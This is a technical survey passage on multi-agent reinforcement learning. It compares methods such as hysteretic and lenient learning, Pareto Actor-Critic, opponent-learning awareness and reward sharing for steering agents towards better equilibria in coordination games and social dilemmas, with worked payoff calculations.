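Several methods lead agents to the better equilibrium in small games where independent learners usually miss it. Most of them make an agent judge an action more by its result with a well-coordinated partner than by its average result. There is less evidence from larger tasks, and each method is known to fail in some games. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

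### Making low rewards count less

Relative overgeneralisation occurs because a risky action yields low rewards while the partner is still playing almost at random. The simplest remedy is to make low rewards change an agent's estimate less than high ones do.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2007, does this with two learning rates. After action $a$ yields reward $r$ in a one-step game, the agent updates its estimate $Q(a)$ as follows:

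$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha_+\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a) \\ \alpha_-\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a) \end{cases}$$

The rate for disappointments, $\alpha_-$, is smaller than $\alpha_+$. Suppose $\alpha_+$ is 0.1, $\alpha_-$ is 0.01 and the estimate for row 1 of the penalty game is 0. A reward of 10 raises the estimate to 1, while a penalty of −25 lowers it only to −0.25. An ordinary learner with a single rate of 0.1 would lower it to −2.5.

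With small learning rates, the estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections cancel. Let $\rho$ be the ratio $\alpha_-/\alpha_+$. Against a random partner, row 1 pays $k$, 0 and 10 equally often, and row 2 pays 0, 2 and 0. As long as row 1's estimate is not negative, the two estimates settle at

$$Q_1 = \frac{10 + k\rho}{1 + 2\rho}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2}{1 + 2\rho}$$

| Ratio $\rho$ | Row 1, $k=-25$ | Row 1, $k=-100$ | Row 2 |
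|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary learning) | −5 | −30 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 6.25 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 7.95 | 4.55 | 1.82 |
| 0 (fully optimistic) | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Row 1 looks better to an agent than row 2 when $\rho$, the ratio of its learning rate for disappointments to its learning rate for good surprises, is below $8/|k|$, where $k$ is the penalty. Ordinary learning uses the same rate for both ($\rho = 1$), which gives the familiar limit of $k = -8$. At a penalty of −100, $\rho$ must be below 0.08. In the climbing game, the same calculation requires $\rho$ to be below 1/7.

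The agents must then agree on a corner, and a little pessimism helps. If agent 2 plays column 3 more often than column 1, row 1 brings fewer penalties than row 3, so a hysteretic agent 1 gradually comes to prefer row 1. A fully optimistic agent remembers only the best reward it has had from each action, which is 10 for both rows, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Lauer and Riedmiller, who proposed the fully optimistic rule in 2000, dealt with this by letting an agent change its preferred action only when its highest estimate rises. The first time the agents land on a corner worth 10, both adopt the actions they just played and keep them from then on.

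Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, makes the optimism temporary. Agents overlook low rewards at first and take more of them into account as training continues. In one simple form, an agent updates its estimate with the best of its last $m$ rewards from an action and gradually reduces $m$. Against a random partner in the penalty game, row 1 then looks better than row 2 if

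$$|k| < 8\,(3^m - 2^m)$$

The limit is 8 for $m=1$, 40 for $m=2$ and 152 for $m=3$, so keeping the best of three rewards is enough even at a penalty of −100. Later versions adapt the idea to larger tasks. Christianos and colleagues describe one, Lenient-DQN, that stores a decaying "temperature" with each past experience to determine how lenient the agent is when learning from it.

### When luck looks like coordination

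All these rules treat a low reward as the partner's mistake and a high one as a sign of what good coordination can achieve. This is reasonable if rewards depend only on the agents' actions, but if they also depend on chance, a high reward may just be luck.

Suppose the centre cell of the penalty game gives a reward of 14 half the time and −10 the other half, so its average is still 2. A fully optimistic agent soon records a value of 14 for row 2 and 10 for row 1. Both agents therefore settle on the centre and earn 2 on average, although they could earn 10 every time.

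Hysteretic learning has the same problem. With a penalty of −25 and a ratio of 0.1, row 2's estimate against a random partner rises to 8.7, above row 1's 6.25. No other ratio helps, because any added optimism that raises row 1's estimate also makes the gamble in the centre look better. Keeping the best of three rewards also fails at a penalty of −100, where row 2's estimate is 5.9 and row 1's is only 3.3.

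The agents would avoid this mistake if they recorded each other's actions. They could then average out the luck in the rewards for each joint action, and be optimistic only about which joint action the team will choose.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on optimism as risk-seeking, replace these rules of thumb with a quantity from the mathematics of risk. In a one-step game, an agent values an action at

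$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

where the average is over the partner's current policy. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the highest possible reward.

The formula also has an interpretation in terms of an imagined policy. Its value equals

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

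The agent assumes that its partner plays some better policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the partner's actual policy $\pi$, but incurs a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. If the partner already plays column 3 fairly often, the penalty for assuming it plays column 3 more often is small.

In the penalty game with $k=-100$, setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises row 1's value against a random partner from −30 to 2.1, while row 2's barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.71. Unlike the hysteretic ratio, $\beta$ does not need adjusting to the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.08$, row 1 has a higher value than row 2 however large the penalty is, because $e^{\beta k}$ can't fall below zero.

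In games with states, the definition also separates luck from coordination by applying the exponential weighting to the agents' choices but taking an ordinary average over chance events in the environment. However, the version in which each agent learns on its own from samples assumes deterministic transitions. An agent using it on the penalty game with a random centre would again prefer row 2, because it would weight the lucky 14 as if its partner had caused it.

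Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the game can start in any state, a deterministic joint policy is a resting point of their gradient method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Optimism adds no imagined improvement when agents already play deterministically, because the penalty for any deviation is infinite. Optimism can therefore change which starting policies lead to the worse equilibrium, but learning can still stop there.

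In the first experiment, two agents each move around a ring of four positions. The best outcome is for both to stand at position 2, but the team loses 10 if one strays to a neighbouring position. If both stand at position 4, they are at a safer but worse equilibrium. With exact values, agents using the ordinary method spent most of their time at the worse equilibrium, while agents using the optimistic method spent most of their time at the best one.

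In the second experiment, which is less conclusive, two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the centre. Over ten seeds, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. Its leads of 1.3 and 2.1 points are each about one and a half standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

### Pareto Actor-Critic

Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC), the method that Christianos and colleagues propose, takes the optimistic view of partners to its limit but bases it on the partners' recorded actions. In a no-conflict game, the joint policy that is best for one agent is best for all. An agent can therefore assume that the others will do whatever is best for it, because that is also best for them. If $\pi_{-i}^+$ stands for the policies of the others that would maximise agent $i$'s return, each agent looks for

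$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} G_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^+)$$

In the stag hunt, a hunter with a random partner earns 2 on average from hunting the stag and 2.5 from hunting the hare. If the hunter instead assumes that the partner will do what is best for the hunter, it expects the partner to hunt the stag in both cases, because even a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2 when the partner does so. The stag is then worth 4 and the hare 3. These values don't depend on how often the partner actually hunts hares, so the hunter moves towards the stag from any starting policy.

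To compute these values, the algorithm trains a critic that estimates the value of every joint action. Where an ordinary policy gradient uses the average value of action $a_1$ over the partner's current policy, Pareto-AC uses the maximum:

$$\sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2)\, Q(a_1, a_2) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \max_{a_2} Q(a_1, a_2)$$

The change reverses the ranking of agent 1's actions in both of the three-action games:

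| Agent 1's action | Climbing: average | Climbing: maximum | Penalty −100: average | Penalty −100: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.7 | 6 | −30 | 10 |
| Row 2 | −7.7 | 7 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Row 3 | −6.3 | 11 | −30 | 10 |

The critic learns from the agents' actual play. In a multi-step game, its target for a joint action is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. To compute that value, the algorithm samples agent $i$'s action from its current policy and chooses the other agents' actions to maximise the value. After training, each agent needs only its actor.

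Because the critic is trained on each reward together with the joint action that produced it, it can average out the randomness in the rewards. In the penalty game, it would value the centre, where the reward is random, at 2 and the corners at 10. The critic's training data must include a good joint action before taking the maximum over its values can identify that action, so early exploration remains important.

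Christianos and colleagues use an earlier result on single-agent learning to argue that, when policies are stored as tables, small updates never lower $V^{\pi^+}$, the value an agent would get if its partners behaved as it assumes. The team's actual return can still fall, because during training the agents repeatedly lose reward by attempting coordination that their real partners do not match.

### Two equally good outcomes

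Friend-Q, which Michael Littman proposed in 2001, relies on the same assumption but has no separate actor. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action and plays its own part in the one with the highest estimate. In a one-step game with a single best joint action, the agents reliably reach the best equilibrium once their estimates are accurate.

The penalty game has two best joint actions, and small estimation errors determine which one an agent picks. Agent 1 might estimate 10.01 for row 1 with column 3 and 9.99 for row 3 with column 1, while agent 2's estimates are reversed. Agent 1 then plays row 1 and agent 2 plays column 1, so they receive the penalty. Agents from separate training runs can clash in the same way, but these agents trained together.

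In Christianos and colleagues' experiments, Friend-Q agents received either 10 or −100 at every evaluation in this game. If the two were equally likely, the average would be −45. The agents would have to agree more than 92.7% of the time to average more than the 2 from the safe outcome.

Pareto-AC settled on one of the corners, but its objective doesn't explain how. The imagined partner responds to whichever row agent 1 plays, but a real partner cannot see that row in advance. With exact values, rows 1 and 3 are therefore both worth 10 to agent 1, whichever column agent 2 favours. Christianos and colleagues attribute the choice between the equivalent equilibria to the policy network. This is plausible because errors in the critic could favour the joint actions that the agents play most, but the paper's experiments do not isolate the mechanism.

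### How well Pareto Actor-Critic works

Christianos and colleagues compared the algorithm with seven others: MAA2C, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, Friend-Q and QTRAN, another value-decomposition method. They also tested PACDCG, their version of the algorithm for larger teams. Each result comes from five seeds, and no agents shared parameters.

Christianos and colleagues first tested the algorithms on the 21 structurally distinct two-action no-conflict games in which each agent ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Pareto-AC and Friend-Q found the best equilibrium of every game with every seed. MAA2C and IQL missed it in some runs of three games. Christianos and colleagues note that 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium.

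The other six games are also easier than they may seem, because the action that leads to the best outcome earns at least as much as the alternative against a random partner. That action gives a reward of either 4 or a lower amount $x$, and the alternative gives the remaining two ranks, which sum to $6-x$. The first sum, $4+x$, is at least as large as the second because $x$ is at least 1. In the three games that MAA2C and IQL missed, the two actions tie at an average of 2.5 for at least one agent. The stag hunt with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 0 is harder than any game in this set.

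The three larger matrix games are a harder test. The third is a three-agent version of the climbing game. The agents receive 11 if all three choose their first action, and lose 30 in several cases where only two do.

| Algorithm | Climbing, 2 agents | Climbing, 3 agents | Penalty −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-AC | Best | Best | Best |
| PACDCG | Best | Worse | Best |
| QPLEX | Best | Worse | Best |
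| Friend-Q | Best | Best | No equilibrium |
| MAA2C, MAPPO | Worse | Worse | Best |

Pareto-AC was the only algorithm to reach a best equilibrium in all three.

In Boulder Push, two agents on an eight-by-eight grid have to push a boulder to the edge together. Each successful push earns 0.1, a push by one agent alone brings a penalty of 0.1, and finishing the task earns 1. The best possible expected return is 1.35 per agent. Pareto-AC had the highest returns, followed by VDN and QMIX, whose agents learned the task but pushed alone more often. However, Pareto-AC's returns were negative for the first half of training, and a team learning on real equipment would incur those losses.

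The foraging tasks add a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt to lift food, against a reward of 1 for a successful one. The penalty makes doing nothing a more stable equilibrium than in ordinary cooperative foraging, where an agent that tries alone loses nothing. When both agents are next to the food, the expected immediate reward for an attempt is positive only if the partner tries more than 3/8 of the time. A partner that picks at random among five actions tries 1/5 of the time, so an early attempt loses 0.28 on average.

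With two agents, only Pareto-AC and PACDCG had returns clearly above zero. With three agents, where two are sometimes enough to collect the food, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum return of 1. PACDCG and MAPPO reached about 0.6, from which Christianos and colleagues infer that these two algorithms could not collect food that needed all three agents. These are the clearest results from tasks with states, because the rules make the bad equilibrium easy to identify and the best return is known.

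### What the maximum costs

The critic has to evaluate every combination of the other agents' actions for every state in a training batch. With five actions per agent, that means five combinations for two agents and $5^9$, or almost two million, for ten. The network's input grows linearly with the number of agents, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially.

PACDCG avoids this by approximating the value of a joint action as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents. It can then search for the best joint action by passing messages between agents in a graph, without listing every combination. Christianos and colleagues ran it on two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents. These tasks do not punish failed coordination heavily, so the results show that the computation is feasible but not whether the algorithm selects the better equilibrium.

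The three-agent climbing game shows what the approximation loses. Agents 1 and 2 both choosing their first action is worth 11 if agent 3 does the same and −30 if it doesn't, and a term for one pair cannot depend on the third agent. Consider the eight joint actions in which each agent uses its first or second action. In any sum of pairwise terms, the values of these eight, added and subtracted in a certain pattern, must cancel out. In the actual game they come to 94:

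$$11 - 3 \times (-30) + 3 \times 0 - 7 = 94$$

Any pairwise approximation must therefore be off by at least 94/8, or 11.75, for at least one of the eight joint actions. PACDCG settled on a worse equilibrium in this game, and Christianos and colleagues also suspect that the pairwise approximation is the cause.

Taking a maximum over uncertain estimates also tends to select ones that are too high, and each update passes the error on to earlier states. In the two-agent foraging task, the critic's estimates rose well above those of other versions early in training, and the agents ended with lower returns. Christianos and colleagues fixed this by using the rewards from several actual steps before applying the maximum. With 2, 5 or 10 steps, the estimates stayed close to the returns and the agents solved the task. The critic's target then depends partly on the partners' real behaviour, so its values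 no longer correspond exactly to the optimistic assumption. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for the change.

The difficulty of exploration also limits how far learners can be steered. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents foraging on a 20-by-20 grid could face $10^{26}$ states, with about a million joint actions in each. If only a few of those joint actions succeed, the agents may never try one that does.

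### A disagreement with the 2021 benchmark

Published results for MAA2C and MAPPO in the penalty game conflict. In their 2021 benchmark, Papoudakis and colleagues found that with a penalty of −100, both algorithms earned 50 out of 250, the return of the safe equilibrium. Christianos and colleagues, in the 2023 version of their paper, report that both reached a best equilibrium. The two teams share members, and both used the EPyMARL code. In both papers, MAA2C and MAPPO missed the best outcome in the two-agent climbing game.

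The experiments differed in several ways:

| | 2021 benchmark | Pareto-AC paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Tested with and without | None |
| Entropy bonus | Fixed coefficient of 0.001 | Large at first, then gradually reduced |
| Reward standardisation | Yes | Not stated |
| Episode length | 25 steps | Not stated for matrix games |
| Tuning criterion | Highest maximum return, three seeds | Highest return averaged over training, five seeds |

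Parameter sharing alone can't explain the conflict, since both algorithms also failed without it in the benchmark. The Pareto-AC paper describes the changing entropy bonus for actor-critic methods in general but lists exact settings only for Pareto-AC and PACDCG. For Pareto-AC in the penalty game, the entropy coefficient fell from 4 to 0.1 over the first 80% of training. Without the settings for MAA2C and MAPPO, we can't tell which difference mattered.

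Researchers could settle this by running MAA2C with each kind of entropy bonus, with and without reward standardisation, and with episodes of 1 and 25 steps. Twenty seeds for each of the eight combinations would take only 160 short runs. Until someone does this, the failures at −100 may be specific to how the benchmark configured MAA2C and MAPPO.

### Influencing how the partner learns

Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and accounts for partners' learning. Shcherbinin and colleagues study this approach with Meta-MAPG, a 2021 algorithm that estimates how an agent's current policy will affect later updates. They split each update into the ordinary policy gradient, an own-learning term for the effect on the agent's later updates, and a peer-learning term for the effect on its partners'.

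A simplified calculation for the stag hunt shows what the peer-learning term does. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two hunters go for the stag. Hunter 1's expected return is

$$G_1 = 3p_1p_2 + p_2 - 2p_1 + 2$$

The ordinary gradient for hunter 1 is $3p_2 - 2$, which is negative whenever $p_2$ is below two thirds. But hunter 2 also follows its gradient, $3p_1 - 2$. If it takes a step of size $\eta$, raising $p_1$ slightly raises hunter 2's next $p_2$ by $3\eta$ times as much. Each unit of $p_2$ is worth $3p_1 + 1$ to hunter 1, so the peer-learning term is

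$$3\eta\,(3p_1 + 1)$$

When both probabilities are 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.2 and the peer-learning term is 0.84. Hunter 1 therefore moves towards the stag, whereas ordinary learning would lead it to the hare from the same point.

Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the region from which learning is guaranteed to reach a chosen equilibrium grows under an alignment condition. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the combined correction changes as the policies move away from the target. The condition is

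$$\mu_M = -\lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{J + J^{\top}}{2}\right) > 0$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. In other words, near the target the correction must pull policies closer together from every direction. If $\mu$ measures the pull of ordinary learning, $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction and $L$ limits how fast the pull can change, the guaranteed radius increases from $\mu/(2L)$ to $(\mu + \lambda\mu_M)/(2L)$ for a small enough $\lambda$. The correction also moves the centre of the region slightly. More runs will reach the target only if the starting policies fall inside the new region more often than the old one.

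This condition is stricter than requiring the correction to point towards the target. In the simplified stag hunt, the peer-learning term always points towards the stag, but it gets stronger as the hunters approach, so $\mu_M$ is negative. The correction can still help in such cases, although the theorem does not cover them.

Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure $\mu_M$ in their experiments, but they checked the direction of the first correction at 441 starting points in a stag hunt. On a scale where 1 means pointing exactly towards mutual cooperation, the average was 0.83. The share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG, and to 62.8% in a separate test with a stronger correction. Rescaling the ordinary updates to the same size had no comparable effect.

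Comparing the two terms separately over 100 seeds showed that nearly all the benefit came from the partners' side:

| Method | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

The figures are the shares of runs that ended in cooperation, which can be an equilibrium when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated.

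A permanent correction can make learning stop somewhere other than the original equilibrium. The proposed solution is to apply the correction early in training, then reduce it to zero and finish with ordinary policy gradient. In a test with 80 seeds, this schedule reached cooperation in 42.5% of stag hunts, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on, so its advantage is so far theoretical.

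With neural networks, the benefit nearly disappeared. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the peer-learning version's average depended on a single run, and all 25 runs that switched the correction off at a fixed time failed. The other environments showed no clear difference between the methods. The theorem covers only agents that have entered the right region before the switch, which is hard to check in a large task.

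### Updates that help every agent

Le and Ta (2025) argue in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents which optimise only their own rewards will always risk a suboptimal result, and that they need to consider one another's rewards. Le and Ta treat each agent's return as a separate objective and adapt the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a method for improving several objectives at once.

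If $g_i$ is the direction that raises agent $i$'s return fastest when all policies can change, MGDA moves along a weighted average of these directions. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) gives the rule for choosing the weights, which makes the average as short as possible:

$$\min_{w}\left\| \sum_i w_i\, g_i \right\|^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

*Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds the direction in which the smallest improvement among the objectives is as large as possible. It stops when no small change would improve every objective.

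In the stag hunt, when each agent hunts stag with probability 0.5, agent 1's return rises fastest in the direction $(-0.5,\ 2.5)$ and agent 2's in the direction $(2.5,\ -0.5)$. MGDA takes the average, $(1,\ 1)$, so both agents become more likely to hunt stag. If they start with equal probabilities, they learn to hunt stag together from any starting probability above 1/6. When each follows its own gradient, they must start above 2/3.

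However, MGDA can stop too soon. If agent 1's return cannot rise, $g_1$ is zero, and the shortest average puts all its weight on $g_1$. The update then stops even if agent 2 could gain without lowering agent 1's return. The outcome is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative makes every agent strictly better off. For example, returns of 5 and 1 can be weakly Pareto-optimal even when returns of 5 and 3 are available.

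Le and Ta observe that this happens often in multi-agent learning and propose a modified algorithm, MGDA++, to correct it. They prove that MGDA++ reaches a Pareto-optimal solution in the full sense when there are two objectives, both smooth and convex. They also report that it found better policies than other methods in cooperative grid tasks.

The proof does not cover the stag hunt because the game's returns do not have the required shape. If both hunters always take the hare, any small change that helps one hurts the other, even though a large joint change to the stag would help both. A method that makes only small changes that benefit everyone therefore stays there. In the climbing game, all agents have the same return, so their directions $g_i$ are identical and MGDA reduces to ordinary gradient ascent, which can stop at 7.

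*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) reports a related result with the same limit. Robots take turns choosing their best response to the others' choices, using a utility that includes the others' interests. They reach a Pareto-optimal solution if the shared objective is strictly concave in all the robots' choices together, and so has a single peak. The guarantee no longer holds if the objective is strictly concave only in each robot's own choices, because the objective can have several peaks, and no robot gains by leaving one on its own.

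## What happens when the agents' interests conflict?

When agents' interests conflict, a poor outcome may be the only equilibrium, as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where agents that learn correctly end up defecting. If the same agents meet repeatedly, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, but agents that ignore each other's learning usually still defect. Learning rules that take the partner's learning into account have had some success as remedies, as have changes to the rewards or rules of the game. Calculations without a named source are original.

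### Why coordination methods fail in a one-shot dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the agents' probabilities of cooperating, agent 1's expected return is

$$G_1 = 1 - p_1 + 4p_2 - p_1p_2$$

Agent 1's gradient with respect to its own policy is $-(1+p_2)$, which is negative whatever the partner does and largest in magnitude when the partner always cooperates. Every gradient step therefore makes agent 1 more likely to defect, and the same holds for agent 2. Learning converges to mutual defection from every starting policy except those that never defect.

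Optimism about the partner, which helped in the stag hunt, does not help here. An optimistic agent expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it defects. Hysteretic and lenient learners also defect, since defecting gives a higher reward whatever the partner does.

Accounting for the partner's learning pushes agent 1 slightly further towards defection. Each unit increase in $p_2$ raises agent 1's payoff by $4-p_1$, but raising $p_1$ strengthens the partner's incentive to defect. If the partner takes steps of size $\eta$, the peer-learning term is therefore $-\eta(4-p_1)$.

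MGDA, which searches for changes that help every agent, would lead two agents with equal starting probabilities to mutual cooperation. It does this by letting each agent's return influence both policies. The outcome is not an equilibrium, because an agent maximising only its own return would gain 2 by defecting.

### What repetition changes

Suppose the agents play the same game repeatedly and remember what happened. The discount factor $\gamma$ can then represent the probability of another round. A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

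If both agents use it, each earns $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. At $\gamma = 0.3$, cooperating earns about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the threat is too weak. The threat also fails if both agents know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

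Grim trigger is one example of a general result, the folk theorem. If the players can together produce average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game achieves those payoffs, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can hold an agent down to 1 per round, so the theorem applies to any achievable pair of average payoffs in which both agents get more than 1.

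Mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside those the theorem establishes, because if one agent always defects, the other can do no better than always defect too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for several ways of supporting cooperation and point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them.

Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total returns for two of the possible strategies are:

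| | Agent 2: grim trigger | Agent 2: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Agent 1: always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner uses it with a probability above 1/17, or about 6%. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold is one half. Learning agents may still fail to cooperate in long games, where the threshold is low, because they start with nearly random policies that hardly respond to the partner's actions, not with these two strategies. Defecting against such a partner earns more reward in every round and goes unpunished, so agents may learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

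### Dilemmas that take many steps

In most practical tasks, cooperating takes a whole course of behaviour instead of a single action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to games with states. They sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, then compare the returns $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for a lone defector and $S$ for its partner. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state,

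$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S$$

and agents have at least one of two reasons to defect: greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$).

The experiments trained agents with independent deep Q-learning in two grid games. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

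In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn a reward if they are close together when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger or when they could be farther apart and still earn it.

Leibo and colleagues paired policies trained under different conditions and recorded the returns in a two-by-two table to see what kind of dilemma each game contained. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced stag hunts and games of chicken, in which each agent wants to defect only if the other cooperates.

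Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because aiming a beam at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The payoff table alone would not predict this difference. A low rate of cooperation can therefore reflect how hard cooperation is to learn, as well as the incentive to defect.

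### Changing the learner

One response is to keep the rewards and make each agent consider how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule known as LOLA. Agent 1 improves the return it would get after agent 2's next learning step:

$$G_1(\pi_1,\ \pi_2 + \Delta\pi_2), \qquad \Delta\pi_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_2} G_2(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

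Agent 2's policy update, $\Delta\pi_2$, depends on agent 1's policy, $\pi_1$, so agent 1 can favour policies that lead agent 2 to learn to cooperate. This is possible in a repeated game because an agent can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, well above the 1/2 that grim trigger again needs to sustain cooperation.

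Over 50 runs with exact gradients, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The ordinary learners' standard deviation of 0.14 matches 49 runs at −2 and one at −1, so they probably failed to cooperate in all but one run. Most LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last action. When agents estimated gradients from sampled play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

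They also checked whether an agent would gain by choosing a different learning rule:

| Agent's rule | Return against an ordinary learner | Return against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

Second-order LOLA assumes that the partner uses LOLA. Ordinary LOLA did best against both kinds of partner, although the comparison covered only three of the many possible learning rules.

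The main objection to LOLA is that it depends on information and assumptions about the partner. It assumes the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent's update assumes it will shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA agents can also move away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay. *LOQA* (2024) lists later methods that address these problems, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

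LOLA also uses the partner's policy parameters, which a competitor would have little reason to reveal. An agent can estimate them from the partner's behaviour, but LOLA agents cooperate less when they rely on estimates. In the Coin Game, each agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin has the partner's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for agents that pick up coins indiscriminately.

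### Changing the game

The other response is to change what the agents are rewarded for. Suppose each agent values one unit of its partner's reward as much as $r$ units of its own. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth $3 + 3r$ and defecting 5. When the partner defects, cooperating is worth $5r$ and defecting $1 + r$. Cooperating is better in both cases if $r$ is above 2/3. If $r$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so one cooperates and the other defects.

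A tax of more than 2 on defecting also makes cooperation better whatever the partner does, much like the toll on Pigou's narrow road. A contract that obliges a lone defector to pay its partner more than 2 can have the same effect without an outside authority to collect the money. Agents that respond correctly will cooperate, so they never pay the tax or the compensation.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested reward sharing in nine multi-step dilemmas, using IPPO and several values of the same ratio. These are the average returns in four of them:

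| Environment | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

Agents needed to share only a little in Coop Mining, where they can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. They needed to share much more in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents strip a patch bare, and in Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away.

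In Clean Up, the most informative case, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which earns them nothing directly. Selfish agents earned nothing. Agents with fully shared rewards earned 970, far below the 1,780 earned by agents at a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and lets lazy agents benefit from the work of others.

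The dilemma cannot explain that shortfall, because the best joint policy is an equilibrium when rewards are fully shared, and a policy worth 1,780 was available. The agents either failed to reach an equilibrium or settled on a worse one. Changing the rewards had replaced the conflict of interest with the coordination problem found in common-reward games.

Agents trained on shared rewards can also be easy to exploit. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) created 21 environments and about 85 test scenarios in which agents meet unfamiliar partners. They trained three algorithms for a billion steps per agent, with individual rewards and with shared ones. In Melting Pot's version of Clean Up, only the agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random play.

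However, agents with shared rewards did worse than selfish ones across all the tests. In an eight-player stag hunt, two of the algorithms did about equally well in training with either kind of reward, but their shared-reward versions scored closer to random with new partners. These agents had met only cooperators during training and did not learn to protect themselves from defectors.

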